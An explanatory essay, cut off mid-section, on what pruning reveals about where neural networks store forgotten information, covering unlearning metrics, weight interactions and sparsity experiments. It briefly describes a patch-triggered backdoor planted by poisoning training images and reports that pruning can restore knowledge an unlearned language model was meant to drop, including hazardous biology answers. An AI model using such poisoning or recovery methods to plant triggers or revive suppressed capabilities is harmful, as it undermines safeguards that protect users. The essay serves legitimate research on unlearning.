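# What pruning and neuron removal show about where forgotten information is stored in a neural network

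## Unlearning, pruning and three kinds of dependency between weights

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data, or so that it loses a particular skill. A neural network is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers, and the loss measures how far off they are. Each training example changes many weights, and deleting the example from the database afterwards does not undo those changes. Demand for unlearning came first from privacy law, above all the European "right to be forgotten". Copyright disputes, corrupted training data and worries about dangerous knowledge in language models have since added to it.

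Pruning is an older practice that sets weights to zero or removes whole neurons, usually to make a network smaller and faster. Some researchers now prune networks to make them forget. If removing certain neurons makes a network lose a piece of knowledge, those neurons may have stored it, but this inference can fail when weights depend on one another. The inference is also hard to state without first defining what counts as forgetting.

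### Two aims under one word

The forget set is the data whose influence somebody wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the network must keep performing. The obvious method is to train a new network from scratch without the forget set. This retrained model is the standard of success when the aim is to remove the influence of particular data. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, most research concerns approximate unlearning, which means any less computationally demanding procedure that changes the existing network so that it resembles the retrained one.

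Resemblance between an unlearned network and a retrained one needs a careful definition because training is partly random, and two runs on the same data with different starting weights produce different networks. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from privacy theory that compares the networks an unlearning procedure might produce with those that retraining might produce. For any set of possible networks, the probability that either process produces a network in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability for the other process, plus δ. Unlearning is exact if ε and δ are both zero. The only known exact methods for neural networks involve some form of retraining, and ε and δ are unknown for most of the methods that need less computation.

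A model retrained without the forget set can still do well on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set is two circles and a star. Many other circles remain, so the retrained model still gets the two circles right, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Deletion removes only the extra knowledge that came from the forget set. The memorization score measures this extra knowledge for a single example. It is the probability that a network trained with the example classifies it correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. If every example in the forget set has a score near zero, the correct procedure may be to leave the network as it is.

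Removing a skill is a different aim from removing the influence of particular documents. Someone who wants a language model to lose its knowledge of weapons needs more than a model that never saw three documents on the subject. For this aim, Triantafillou and colleagues define the reference as a model trained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, including examples outside the forget set. It may be impossible to list all such examples, and for a general capability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no sensible subset of the data to leave out. Researchers therefore usually judge skill removal by comparing the drop in performance on one dataset with the drop on another. On WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, lower accuracy counts as success.

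Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of data influence "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a concept or behaviour. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose nearly the reverse. They reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion of a specified dataset, judged against retraining, and say that WMDP measures capability suppression. The two aims raise different questions about location. A skill might well be stored in a specific part of the network, but the influence of a few thousand ordinary photographs may not be, because most of them only confirmed what the network learned from the others.

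### How researchers score forgetting

*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of measures that has become common for data deletion in image classifiers. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the network classifies correctly, and forget error, which the paper calls "unlearning accuracy", is the share it misclassifies. Retain accuracy is the share of the retain set that it classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for images that no version of the network has trained on.

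The other measure is membership inference. An attacker uses the network's outputs, such as its confidence, to guess whether an example was in the training data. Here the score is the share of images in the forget set that the attacker classifies as not in the training data.

Jia and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then removed a random tenth of the training images by several methods. Fine-tuning simply trains a little longer on the retain set. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights, with its shape set by how sensitive the network is on the retain set, and influence unlearning estimates from derivatives how the weights would have differed without the forget set. The results, in percent, for networks without any pruning:

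| Method | Forget error | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget images taken for non-training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.41 | 100.00 | 94.42 | 13.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.83 | 96.61 | 90.13 | 14.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.54 | 93.31 | 89.28 | 10.04 |
| Fisher forgetting | 7.84 | 92.05 | 88.10 | 9.52 |
| Influence unlearning | 2.03 | 98.26 | 91.33 | 5.07 |

The retrained model gets 5.41% of the forget set wrong, almost the same as its error on the test images (5.58%), because it saw neither set in training. A good forget error is therefore one close to the retrained model's, and a higher one can be a worse result. A network with an unusually high error on the forget images would even reveal which images they were. Fisher forgetting has the highest forget error but is the worst overall match to the retrained model, since it also loses about 8 points of retain accuracy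 and 6 of test accuracy. Much of its apparent forgetting is general damage. Influence unlearning still classifies the forget images better than a network that never saw them.

The scores in the membership column also mean little unless compared with the retrained model's, because the attack is crude. It classifies about 87% of the forget images as training images of the retrained model, which never trained on them. When the forget set is an entire category, the retrained model's forget error is 100%, because it never learned to give that label. The right score for an unlearned model is then 100%, just as it is 5.41% when the forget set is random, because both figures are the retrained model's error.

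Zhao and colleagues combine the accuracies into one score. They take the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, subtract each from 1, and multiply the three results, so that a perfect match scores 1. On the numbers above, fine-tuning scores 0.91, Fisher forgetting 0.84 and influence unlearning 0.92. But influence unlearning is the furthest from the retrained model on membership inference, which is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

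Membership inference is the wrong test for skill removal. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attacker may fail to recognise the forget examples as training data even though the network retains knowledge of their subject. That leaves the trade-off between damage to the target and damage elsewhere as the measure. Pushing the target score as low as possible is not safe, however. Yoon and colleagues note that if a language model refuses every question, its responses will share no words with the reference answers, whereas a model never trained on the material would often give a partly correct answer.

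### What pruning does to a network

A mask describes any pruned network with a list that has a one or a zero for each weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry keeps the weights marked 1 and zeroes those marked 0. The share of zeros in the mask is the network's sparsity. Magnitude pruning zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and one-shot magnitude pruning does this in a single step to reach the sparsity the user chooses.

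Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network but keeps the network's shape. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or larger units such as the channels of an image network or the attention heads of a language model, and leaves a physically smaller network. A neuron here means one hidden unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights.

Both kinds of pruning need a way to choose what to remove, and most methods score each weight or unit separately. How much we can learn from these scores about where knowledge is stored depends on whether the weights can be considered separately. Weights can depend on each other in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

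Structural coupling comes from the architecture. *DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic case, in which removing neuron k between two layers requires deleting row k of the first layer's weight matrix and column k of the next layer's so that the layers still fit together. Weights that must be removed together form a parameter group, and the shortcut connections in modern networks can extend a group across many layers. An untrained network with random weights has the same groups as a trained one.

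Functional interaction comes from training. Two weights interact when the effect of removing one changes once the other is gone.

Entanglement is the degree to which forget knowledge and retain knowledge use the same weights or the same internal representations (the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside the network). A weight that both the forget set and the retain set rely on is entangled even if it interacts with no other weight. If two weights interact strongly in serving the forget set but do nothing for the retain set, their interaction does not hinder clean forgetting.

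### Interactions as terms in a formula

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early and influential pruning paper, wanted to know how much the loss rises when one deletes a weight. Trying each deletion in turn would have been too laborious, so they approximated the loss near the trained weights. Let d be the list of changes to the weights, g the gradient (the slope of the loss along each weight) and H the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight moves. Then

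change in loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

If training has reached a minimum, every slope is zero and the first term drops out. In the second term, the diagonal entries of H contribute ½H_ii d_i² for each weight, and the off-diagonal entries contribute an interaction, H_ij d_i d_j, for each pair. Deleting weight i means setting d_i = −w_i, so deleting weights i and j together adds H_ij w_i w_j to the sum of the changes in loss from deleting each separately. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) build a pruning method on this pair term and look for weights whose removals cancel one another.

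Two toy networks, each with two weights trained to w1 = w2 = 1, show the effect the pair term can have. In the first, the loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 2)², so the weights must add up to 2. In the second, the loss is ½(w1 − w2)², so the weights only have to be equal. Both losses are zero at (1, 1).

| Removed | Loss ½(w1 + w2 − 2)² | Loss ½(w1 − w2)² |
|---|---|---|
| w1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w2 only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
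| both | 2 | 0 |

The diagonal entries of H are 1 in both cases. The off-diagonal entry is +1 in the sum and −1 in the difference, so removing both weights raises the loss by 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 in the sum and by 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 in the difference. A method that scores one weight at a time can't distinguish the two networks and predicts an increase of 1 for each, which is too low for the sum and too high for the difference.

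For unlearning, scoring weights one at a time can cause a worse problem than a wrong estimate, because the scores don't show which knowledge will be lost when the weights are removed together. Suppose the sum formula is the loss on the forget set and the difference formula is the loss on the retain set, for the same two weights. Scored singly, each weight matters equally to both sets, so anyone relying on those scores would conclude that the two kinds of knowledge can't be separated. But removing both weights raises the forget loss by 2 and leaves the retain loss at zero, which is a clean deletion. If the formulas are swapped, the single scores stay the same, but removing both weights raises the retain loss by 2 and leaves the forget loss at zero.

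The toy sum also shows that removing a weight may tell us little about where information is stored. After w1 is deleted, raising w2 to 2 returns the loss to zero. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, built this kind of compensation into a method that readjusts the surviving weights after every deletion.

### How large the interactions are in real networks

To make the calculation feasible, Le Cun and colleagues knowingly ignored interactions between pairs of weights and assumed that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one separately. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the prediction held for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the real loss rose above the prediction, partly because the ignored interactions became more important and partly because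 the loss is not truly quadratic.

Hassibi and Stork then found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. One problem was exclusive-or, for which a nine-weight network should output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Deleting the weight selected by either magnitude pruning or the diagonal score left the network unable to solve the problem, even after retraining.

The formula assumes that the change to the weights is small and that H stays constant along the way, as the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes, but zeroing a large weight is not a small change. Measuring the damage directly avoids these assumptions. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues removed pairs of adjacent layers from four language models in every combination up to a fixed number of pairs, producing about 53,000 pruned models. They compared the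 damage from each combined removal with the sum of the damage from removing each pair alone. With two pairs removed, the average difference was 7 to 21% of the total damage. With six pairs removed, it was 25 to 50% in the three models they tested that far.

Both signs of interaction from the toy examples appear here. Removing most layers together does more damage than the sum of removing them separately, especially when they are close neighbours. For a few critical layers, the combined damage is less than the sum, because once the model has failed, removing another layer adds little. When three pairs of layers were removed, interactions between pairs accounted for 52 to 76% of the discrepancy, so even a complete table of pairwise interactions would not explain all of it.

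These figures are for whole layers and may not carry over to single weights or neurons. *CoCurve* (2026) looks at smaller units and finds that interactions between the attention and feed-forward parts of language models are, on average, nearly as strong as those within either part, even though the architecture allows a unit to be removed from one part without changing the other. Some of these units have low individual scores but do disproportionate damage when removed together. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same effect when blocks of layers are removed one after another. Some of the remaining blocks become more important and others less, and removing the least important block at each step can produce a different model from removing all the lowest-scoring blocks at once.

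Scoring weights once and pruning the selected ones together is still common. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which tries to prune flattery out of language models, estimates each weight's effect from the first-order term, g·d. That term is a sum over individual weights and omits interactions between them, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Entanglement and what it costs

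The Hessian is always computed for a particular loss, and so for particular data. Measuring entanglement requires comparing two datasets, and researchers mostly compare their representations. Zhao and colleagues divide the spread of the forget and retain examples around their respective centres by the distance of those centres from the overall centre, so a high score means that the representations of the two sets overlap. Every unlearning algorithm they tried did worse on highly entangled forget sets than on less entangled ones.

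Their comparison changes the forget set but keeps the same network. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the network instead. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, separating biology from everything else to different degrees, and then tried to remove the biology. For the same rise in loss on biology articles, the best-separated models had about a quarter as much collateral damage on other articles as less separated models under two unlearning methods, and about three quarters as much under a third, where the error margins overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues concede that the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too, but this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage.

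Overlap in representations does not prove that the same weights are involved. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) goes further and claims that a single weight often serves several concepts, so a weight that scores as important for the forget set is often important for the retain set too.

Researchers who prune a network to make it forget and those who doubt that this can work make different assumptions about how networks store knowledge. Jia and colleagues argue that a sparser network has fewer active weights to correct, so unlearning methods that use little compute bring it closer to the retrained model. Others think skills are stored in neurons distinct enough to be found and removed. Sceptics think knowledge is spread over many weights that also store other knowledge, so pruning either leaves some of it behind or removes too much.

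## The view that sparsity leaves fewer weights to correct

Others had already pruned networks for particular unlearning tasks, but the idea that sparsity helps unlearning methods that need little computation in general dates from 2023, when Jia and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference. Liu (2023), one of Jia's coauthors, explained the intuition in the lecture slides *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*: an approximate method has less room for error when it has fewer weights to modify.

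This argument doesn't depend on where the network stored the forget set, because pruning leaves fewer weights to correct whether the pruned weights held much of the forget information or none of it. So even if the method works very well, we may learn little about storage from its success.

### Four substitutes for retraining

Jia and colleagues tested the idea on the four approximate methods already described. Fine-tuning makes ten passes over the retain set. It doesn't target the forget set, but relies on the tendency of neural networks to get worse at old data when they train only on other data. Gradient ascent makes five passes over the forget set and uses no retain data, so it does nothing to protect the rest of what the network has learned.

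Fisher forgetting is named after the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to each weight. The method adds more noise to weights that matter little for the retain set.

Training on all the data gives each example the same importance in the loss. Influence unlearning asks how the best weights would shift if the forget examples had no importance and the others had slightly more. For a network at a minimum of its loss, the answer simplifies to

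change in weights ≈ H⁻¹ · (sum of the forget-set gradients) / (number of retained examples),

where H is the Hessian. Without H⁻¹, this would be a single step of gradient ascent. With it, the calculation takes in the off-diagonal entries of H and therefore, in principle, the interactions between weights. Inverting H exactly would take far too much computation, so Jia and colleagues use an approximation built from first derivatives.

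Retraining ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 43 minutes. Fine-tuning took two and a half minutes, influence unlearning a little over three, and gradient ascent 20 seconds. Fisher forgetting took 39 minutes, so there is little reason to use it instead of retraining.

### Prune first, then unlearn

Jia and colleagues' "prune first, then unlearn" procedure starts with a network trained on all the data, including the forget set. One-shot magnitude pruning brings the network to the chosen sparsity, usually 95%. One of the four unlearning methods then adjusts the surviving weights, while the pruned ones stay at zero.

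Before unlearning begins, the pruning script in *Unlearn Sparse*, the paper's code repository, resets the surviving weights to the values they had after the eighth pass of the original training, which is called rewinding. It then trains them again under the mask, on data that still includes the forget set.

Because of rewinding, the experiment can't show whether the deleted weights were where the dense network stored the forget data. If pruning had destroyed some of that information, the second round of training would have restored it in the remaining weights. When unlearning begins, the sparse network has learned the forget set just as the dense one had, so the experiment measures how easily a sparse network can be changed.

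Jia and colleagues illustrate this with a test on poisoned data. They added a small patch to 10% of the training images and gave those images a false label, so that the network learned to give that label whenever the patch appeared. Pruning alone had no effect on this backdoor, which worked 100% of the time at every sparsity they tried. Fine-tuning after pruning weakened it, especially at 90% sparsity, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

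### A bound on the distance from the retrained model

The theoretical case for sparsity builds on *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021), which analyzes how far an unlearned network's weights end up from those of a retrained one. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training procedure. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on some of the training data and moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

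Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and let g_i and H_i be the gradient and Hessian for the example used at step i, both computed at θ₀. The first step gives θ₁ = θ₀ − ηg₀. The second step uses a gradient computed at θ₁, where the slope has already changed because of the first step. To a first approximation the new slope is g₁ − ηH₁g₀, so

θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − η(g₀ + g₁) + η²H₁g₀.

Continuing for t steps, and dropping terms with η³ or higher powers, gives

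θ_t ≈ θ₀ − η Σ g_i + η² Σ_i H_i Σ_{j<i} g_j.

The first sum is easy to unlearn because each example contributes its own gradient, and adding that gradient back removes the contribution. This is the simplest form of gradient ascent. The double sum is harder because each term depends on two examples. The step taken on example j changed the gradient later computed on example i. Thudi and colleagues calculate that removing one example from all these terms would take about as much computation as retraining, so they leave the double sum alone and treat its size as the error.

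To estimate that size, they replace the sum of the first i gradients with a fraction i/t of the total movement of the weights, θ_t − θ₀. They also replace each Hessian with σ, the largest factor by which any of the Hessians can stretch a vector. The fractions i/t add up to (t − 1)/2, which gives

error ≤ ½ η² (t − 1) ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ σ.

The replacement is missing a factor of 1/η, because the weights move by η times the sum of the gradients. Including it would change the η² in the bound to η. The omission doesn't affect the role of sparsity.

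Jia and colleagues repeat the derivation for a network with a fixed mask m. Pruned weights never move, so the mask multiplies every gradient and every correction, and the result is

e(m) = O(η² t ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ₀)‖ σ(m)).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". Two parts of the formula can shrink as the mask gains zeros. The first is the distance the weights move, which now counts only the unpruned weights, and the second is σ(m), the largest stretching factor among those weights.

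If all the weights had moved equally far in training, keeping 5% of them would multiply the distance by √0.05, or about 0.22. The bound would then fall by more than three quarters even if σ stayed the same, whichever 5% the mask kept. In reality, weights move by different amounts. Frankle and Carbin noticed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that weights that start small tend to stay small, and pruning then removes them. Magnitude pruning therefore probably removes many weights that hardly moved, in which case it lowers the bound less than a random mask that keeps as many weights.

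The formula also assumes that the remaining weights move as far as they did in the dense network. But a sparse network follows a different path in training, and its weights may have to move further to make up for the missing ones.

Even if the upper bound is correct, a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The derivation covers the deletion of one example by one method, with gradients taken at the starting weights, but in the experiments, gradient ascent starts from the trained weights and deletes thousands of images. The formula also doesn't include the forget example. For an example used once, only t − 1 of the t(t − 1)/2 terms in the double sum involve it, but the estimate counts all of them, so the bound is the same whichever example one deletes and wherever the network stored it.

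Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of forgetting. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, greatly changes the weights without changing the outputs. Thudi and colleagues compared the distance from the retrained weights with a membership-inference score for the deleted example. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

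Thudi and colleagues' formula does track the distance it was designed to estimate. In two tests on ResNet-18, the estimated and actual distances rose together during training, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.97. But the estimate can also be low because the network has learned very little. When they added a strong penalty that kept the weights near their starting values, the estimate fell from 132 to 11.5, and test accuracy fell from 77% to 35%. A very sparse network could be easy to unlearn for the same reason, so the experiments also have to show that the network remains accurate.

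### What happens at 95% sparsity

Jia and colleagues first removed one whole category at a time from CIFAR-10. The average gap in the table is the mean difference from the retrained model on four measures: forget error, membership inference, retain accuracy and test accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and each cell shows the dense model's result followed by the 95%-sparse model's.

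| Method | Forget error | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.99 | 94.83 → 91.80 | 0 → 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.53 → 73.64 | 99.87 → 99.87 | 94.31 → 94.32 | 25.78 → 11.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.08 → 98.09 | 92.60 → 87.74 | 86.64 → 82.58 | 7.12 → 6.41 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.93 → 94.83 | 99.45 → 99.48 | 94.18 → 94.04 | 5.32 → 1.98 |
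| Influence unlearning | 87.82 → 99.47 | 97.98 → 97.24 | 91.42 → 90.76 | 5.41 → 1.10 |

These are large improvements for three of the four methods. After fine-tuning, the dense network still recognises more than three quarters of the images in the deleted category, and the sparse network recognises about a quarter. Influence unlearning on the sparse network comes very close to retraining. Gradient ascent improves the least, although the bound was derived for it. Its forget error improves by 5 points, but it loses another 5 points of accuracy on the data it should keep.

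Each sparse network is compared with a retrained model that is also sparse, and whose test accuracy is 3 points below that of the dense retrained model. Someone who could have retrained the dense network may care more about the gap from the dense retrained model. Measured that way, the gaps for the sparse networks are about 11.0 for fine-tuning, 7.2 for gradient ascent, 1.6 for Fisher forgetting and 1.9 for influence unlearning. The benefit of sparsity remains for three methods and disappears for gradient ascent.

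When the forget set is a random tenth of the images, the gains are smaller. The average gap falls from 2.74 to 1.92 for fine-tuning, from 4.26 to 3.05 for gradient ascent, from 5.08 to 4.50 for Fisher forgetting and from 4.07 to 3.08 for influence unlearning. Sparse retraining lowers test accuracy by about 1 point here.

A random forget set also allows a more direct check for leftover information. The retrained model does about equally well on forget and test images, so a network that makes fewer errors on forget images than on test images probably still benefits from having trained on them. Subtracting forget error from test error in the results of Jia and colleagues gives the following advantage, in percentage points.

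| Method | Dense network | 95%-sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Fisher forgetting | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Influence unlearning | 6.6 | 4.8 |

By this measure, sparsity improves only one method, influence unlearning. After fine-tuning or gradient ascent, the sparse network has at least as large an advantage on the forget images as the dense network does. These two methods bring the forget error close to the retrained model's partly because they make the network less accurate overall, including on the forget set. Sparsity does help fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. There, the advantage after fine-tuning falls from 24.1 points to 18.4, though the sparse retrained model has an advantage of only 2.6.

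### A penalty in place of a mask

Pruning first requires the user to choose a sparsity and train a second time. Jia and colleagues also propose a version that starts from the ordinary dense network and encourages sparsity during unlearning. It fine-tunes on the retain set while minimising

loss on the retain set + γ‖θ‖₁,

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This ℓ1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. Weights that the retain set needs can resist, since shrinking them raises the first term. Weights that served only the forget set have nothing to hold them in place.

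The penalty's strength can stay constant or change during unlearning. Jia and colleagues tried three schedules for it in random forgetting on CIFAR-10, where the retrained model has a forget error of 5.41% and a test accuracy of 94.42%.

| Schedule for γ | Forget error | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.60 | 96.51 | 87.30 | 3.33 |
| Rising | 3.80 | 97.13 | 90.63 | 3.16 |
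| Falling | 5.35 | 97.39 | 91.26 | 1.56 |

A falling penalty works best because it shrinks the weights early and leaves the later passes for recovering accuracy on the retain set. A rising penalty shrinks them most at the end, when there is little time left to recover accuracy. The near-perfect forget error of 5.35% should be read with some caution, since Jia and colleagues chose γ by searching for a good balance between forget error and test accuracy. The network is also 3.4 points more accurate on the forget images than on the test images, about the same gap as after plain fine-tuning.

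Results for whole categories are much stronger. The next table gives the forget error, which should be 100% in every row, after fine-tuning with other datasets and architectures. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. VGG-16, ResNet-20s and ResNet-50 are other image networks, and Swin is a transformer, the type of architecture behind language models.

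| Setting | Dense, fine-tuned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Dense, with ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22.5 | 73.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 15.0 | 46.4 | 93.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.5 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (83% sparse) | 63.6 | 74.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 28.0 | 34.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20s (90% sparse) | 83.1 | 91.7 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.8 | 57.8 | 96.5 |
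| CIFAR-10, Swin | 8.6 | – | 98.8 |

Pruning helps in every setting, but the jump the paper features, from 22.5% to 73.6%, is the largest in the table. On VGG-16 the gain is 7 points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The ℓ1 penalty does better than pruning wherever Jia and colleagues tried both, and it takes almost no more computation than fine-tuning. The penalty lowers test accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 1.5 on ImageNet.

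Sparsity helps only slightly when VGG-16 has to forget randomly chosen images. The retrained models misclassify about 7% of the forget images. After fine-tuning, the error on these images is 0.9% for the dense network and 1.5% for the sparse one, so both still recognise nearly all the forget images. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, pruning raises the forget error after fine-tuning from 0.8% to 8.4%, and the ℓ1 penalty raises it to 20.8%, compared with about 25% for retraining the dense network. The ℓ1 result is the paper's best evidence that a sparsity penalty can remove the influence of individual images, although the method did poorly in a 2026 comparison of unlearning methods.

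### The opposite claim for language models

Jia and colleagues worked only on images. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start from the same observation but reach the opposite conclusion. If pruned weights must stay at zero, unlearning can adjust only the remaining weights. They argue that this makes the model less able to forget, and that achieving the same amount of forgetting with fewer weights requires larger changes, which do more damage elsewhere.

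Wang and colleagues' main test uses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, and TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget the biographies of invented authors. One unlearning method, NPO, trains the model away from its original answers. When NPO removes a tenth of the authors, magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity lowers the overall score, which combines forgetting and general usefulness, from 0.57 to 0.45. Only usefulness gets worse, falling from 0.47 to 0.31, while the forgetting measure rises from 0.74 to 0.79. Higher values on this measure mean more forgetting, since the original model scores 0.06 and the retrained one 0.72, but Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of retained knowledge.

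Other results support them better. On the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, they applied NPO to another language model, Zephyr-7B, and then pruned half of its weights. Pruning raised accuracy on the biology questions, which the model was meant to forget, from 27% to 35%. It also lowered accuracy on general knowledge, which should have stayed the same, from 44% to 38%.

The order of the steps explains much of the disagreement. Jia and colleagues prune before unlearning, while in these baselines Wang and colleagues prune afterwards, which tests whether pruning can undo unlearning. The language results therefore don't refute the image results, but they do give reason to doubt that a drop in performance proves removal. In one example, the unlearned Llama model gave a wrong name for an invented author, then gave the right one after pruning. The half of the weights that survived pruning must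 have kept enough information to produce the name.

### Equal sparsity, different masks

Jia and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the mask, and the results contradict a simple version of their view, in which only the number of remaining weights matters. If that version were true, any two masks with the same sparsity would help equally.

They wanted a pruning method that takes little computation, preserves accuracy and depends as little as possible on the forget set. SynFlow doesn't depend on the forget set at all, because it uses no data. It scores the weights of an untrained network by their contribution to the flow of signals from input to output. One-shot magnitude pruning depends on the forget set somewhat, because it ranks trained weights, which the forget set helped shape. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) focuses on this dependence, since deleted data can influence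 which weights a pruning mask keeps.

Iterative magnitude pruning depends most on the data. Frankle and Carbin introduced it to find small subnetworks that train as well as the full network. *Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a repeated cycle of training the network, pruning a fraction of the remaining weights, and resetting the rest to their early values. The code in *Unlearn Sparse* removes 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so reaching 95% sparsity takes 13 or 14 rounds. Every round trains the network on the full dataset, including the forget set.

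Jia and colleagues then fine-tuned networks at 75% and 95% sparsity. SynFlow and one-shot pruning both improved forget error and membership inference over the dense network, and one-shot pruning usually came closer to retraining. Iterative pruning gave the best test accuracy but did not improve unlearning, and its unlearning scores got worse as sparsity increased. They think this is because the mask depends heavily on the training set, including the forget data.

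SynFlow chooses its pruning mask without any data, so it can't pick out the weights that would store the forget set. Removing those weights therefore can't explain why the sparsity it produces helps.

Iterative pruning's failure is harder to interpret, but the code narrows down the possible causes. Iterative and one-shot pruning use the same script and both rewind to the eighth pass, so the earlier rounds of iterative pruning can affect the final network only through the mask. Which weights survive must therefore matter, perhaps because the mask preserves connections that specifically suit the forget images, as Jia and colleagues believe. Alternatively, the mask might produce a better network, which retains everything it has learned, including the forget set, more strongly. The higher test accuracy fits both explanations.

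Masks can also differ in how many weights they keep in each layer. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) examined masks chosen before training and found that randomly rearranging the kept weights within each layer did not change the network's final accuracy. For those masks, accuracy depended on how many weights each layer kept. If the same is true of unlearning, the difference between iterative and one-shot pruning could come from how many weights each method keeps per layer, even if the mask contains no information about particular images.

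### If the information were spread evenly

If every weight in a dense network carried the same small share of what training on the forget set added, all masks of the same size would remove the same amount of forget information. Most of the evidence for the benefits of sparsity would still look the same.

On this view, the error bound would fall with sparsity, since it depends on how far the surviving weights moved and not on which data moved them. Pruning first would still help fine-tuning, because the network relearns the forget set after pruning and unlearning starts from that new state. Using SynFlow or a smaller network would also help, and there is some sign of the size effect in the results. After plain fine-tuning, the unpruned ResNet-20s, which has far fewer weights than ResNet-18, reaches a forget error of 83.1%, higher than ResNet-18 reaches at 95% sparsity. Size can't be the whole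 explanation, because the larger ResNet-50 also forgets more than the unpruned ResNet-18. Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, so these comparisons are rough.

The ℓ1 penalty would work even if the information were spread evenly through the network, although it looks more like a search for location because it spares the weights that the retain set needs. The penalty would weaken all the weights, training on the retain set would rebuild what that set requires, and nothing would rebuild the rest. Removing a category is an especially weak test because a network can reach a forget error of 100% by never choosing that label, even if its internal representations of the category's images are unchanged.

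Only the iterative mask gives a result that the number of weights can't explain, and even that result doesn't show where the dense network stored the forget set. The mask may carry information about the forget set, or iterative pruning may produce networks that are harder to change. To test this, one could compute the iterative mask from the retain set alone, train the sparse network under that mask on all the data, and then unlearn as before. If fine-tuning then forgot much more, the original mask must have carried information about the forget set. If fine-tuning still failed, the second explanation would be more likely.

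## The view that skills sit in separable neurons

The benefits of sparsity depend mostly on how many weights remain after pruning, so they are weak evidence about where a network stores information. Removing the individual neurons that a skill uses is a more direct test. If a model can still predict ordinary prose after losing the neurons it uses for programming, the two skills must depend on partly different neurons.

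Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made the fullest case that skills can sit in separable neurons. Their method, selective pruning, deletes whole neurons instead of single weights because they were studying separability rather than sparsity. They aimed to remove skills and had no retrained model to compare with for language models, so they judged success by how much more performance dropped on the forget set than on the retain set.

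### Scoring neurons by their activity

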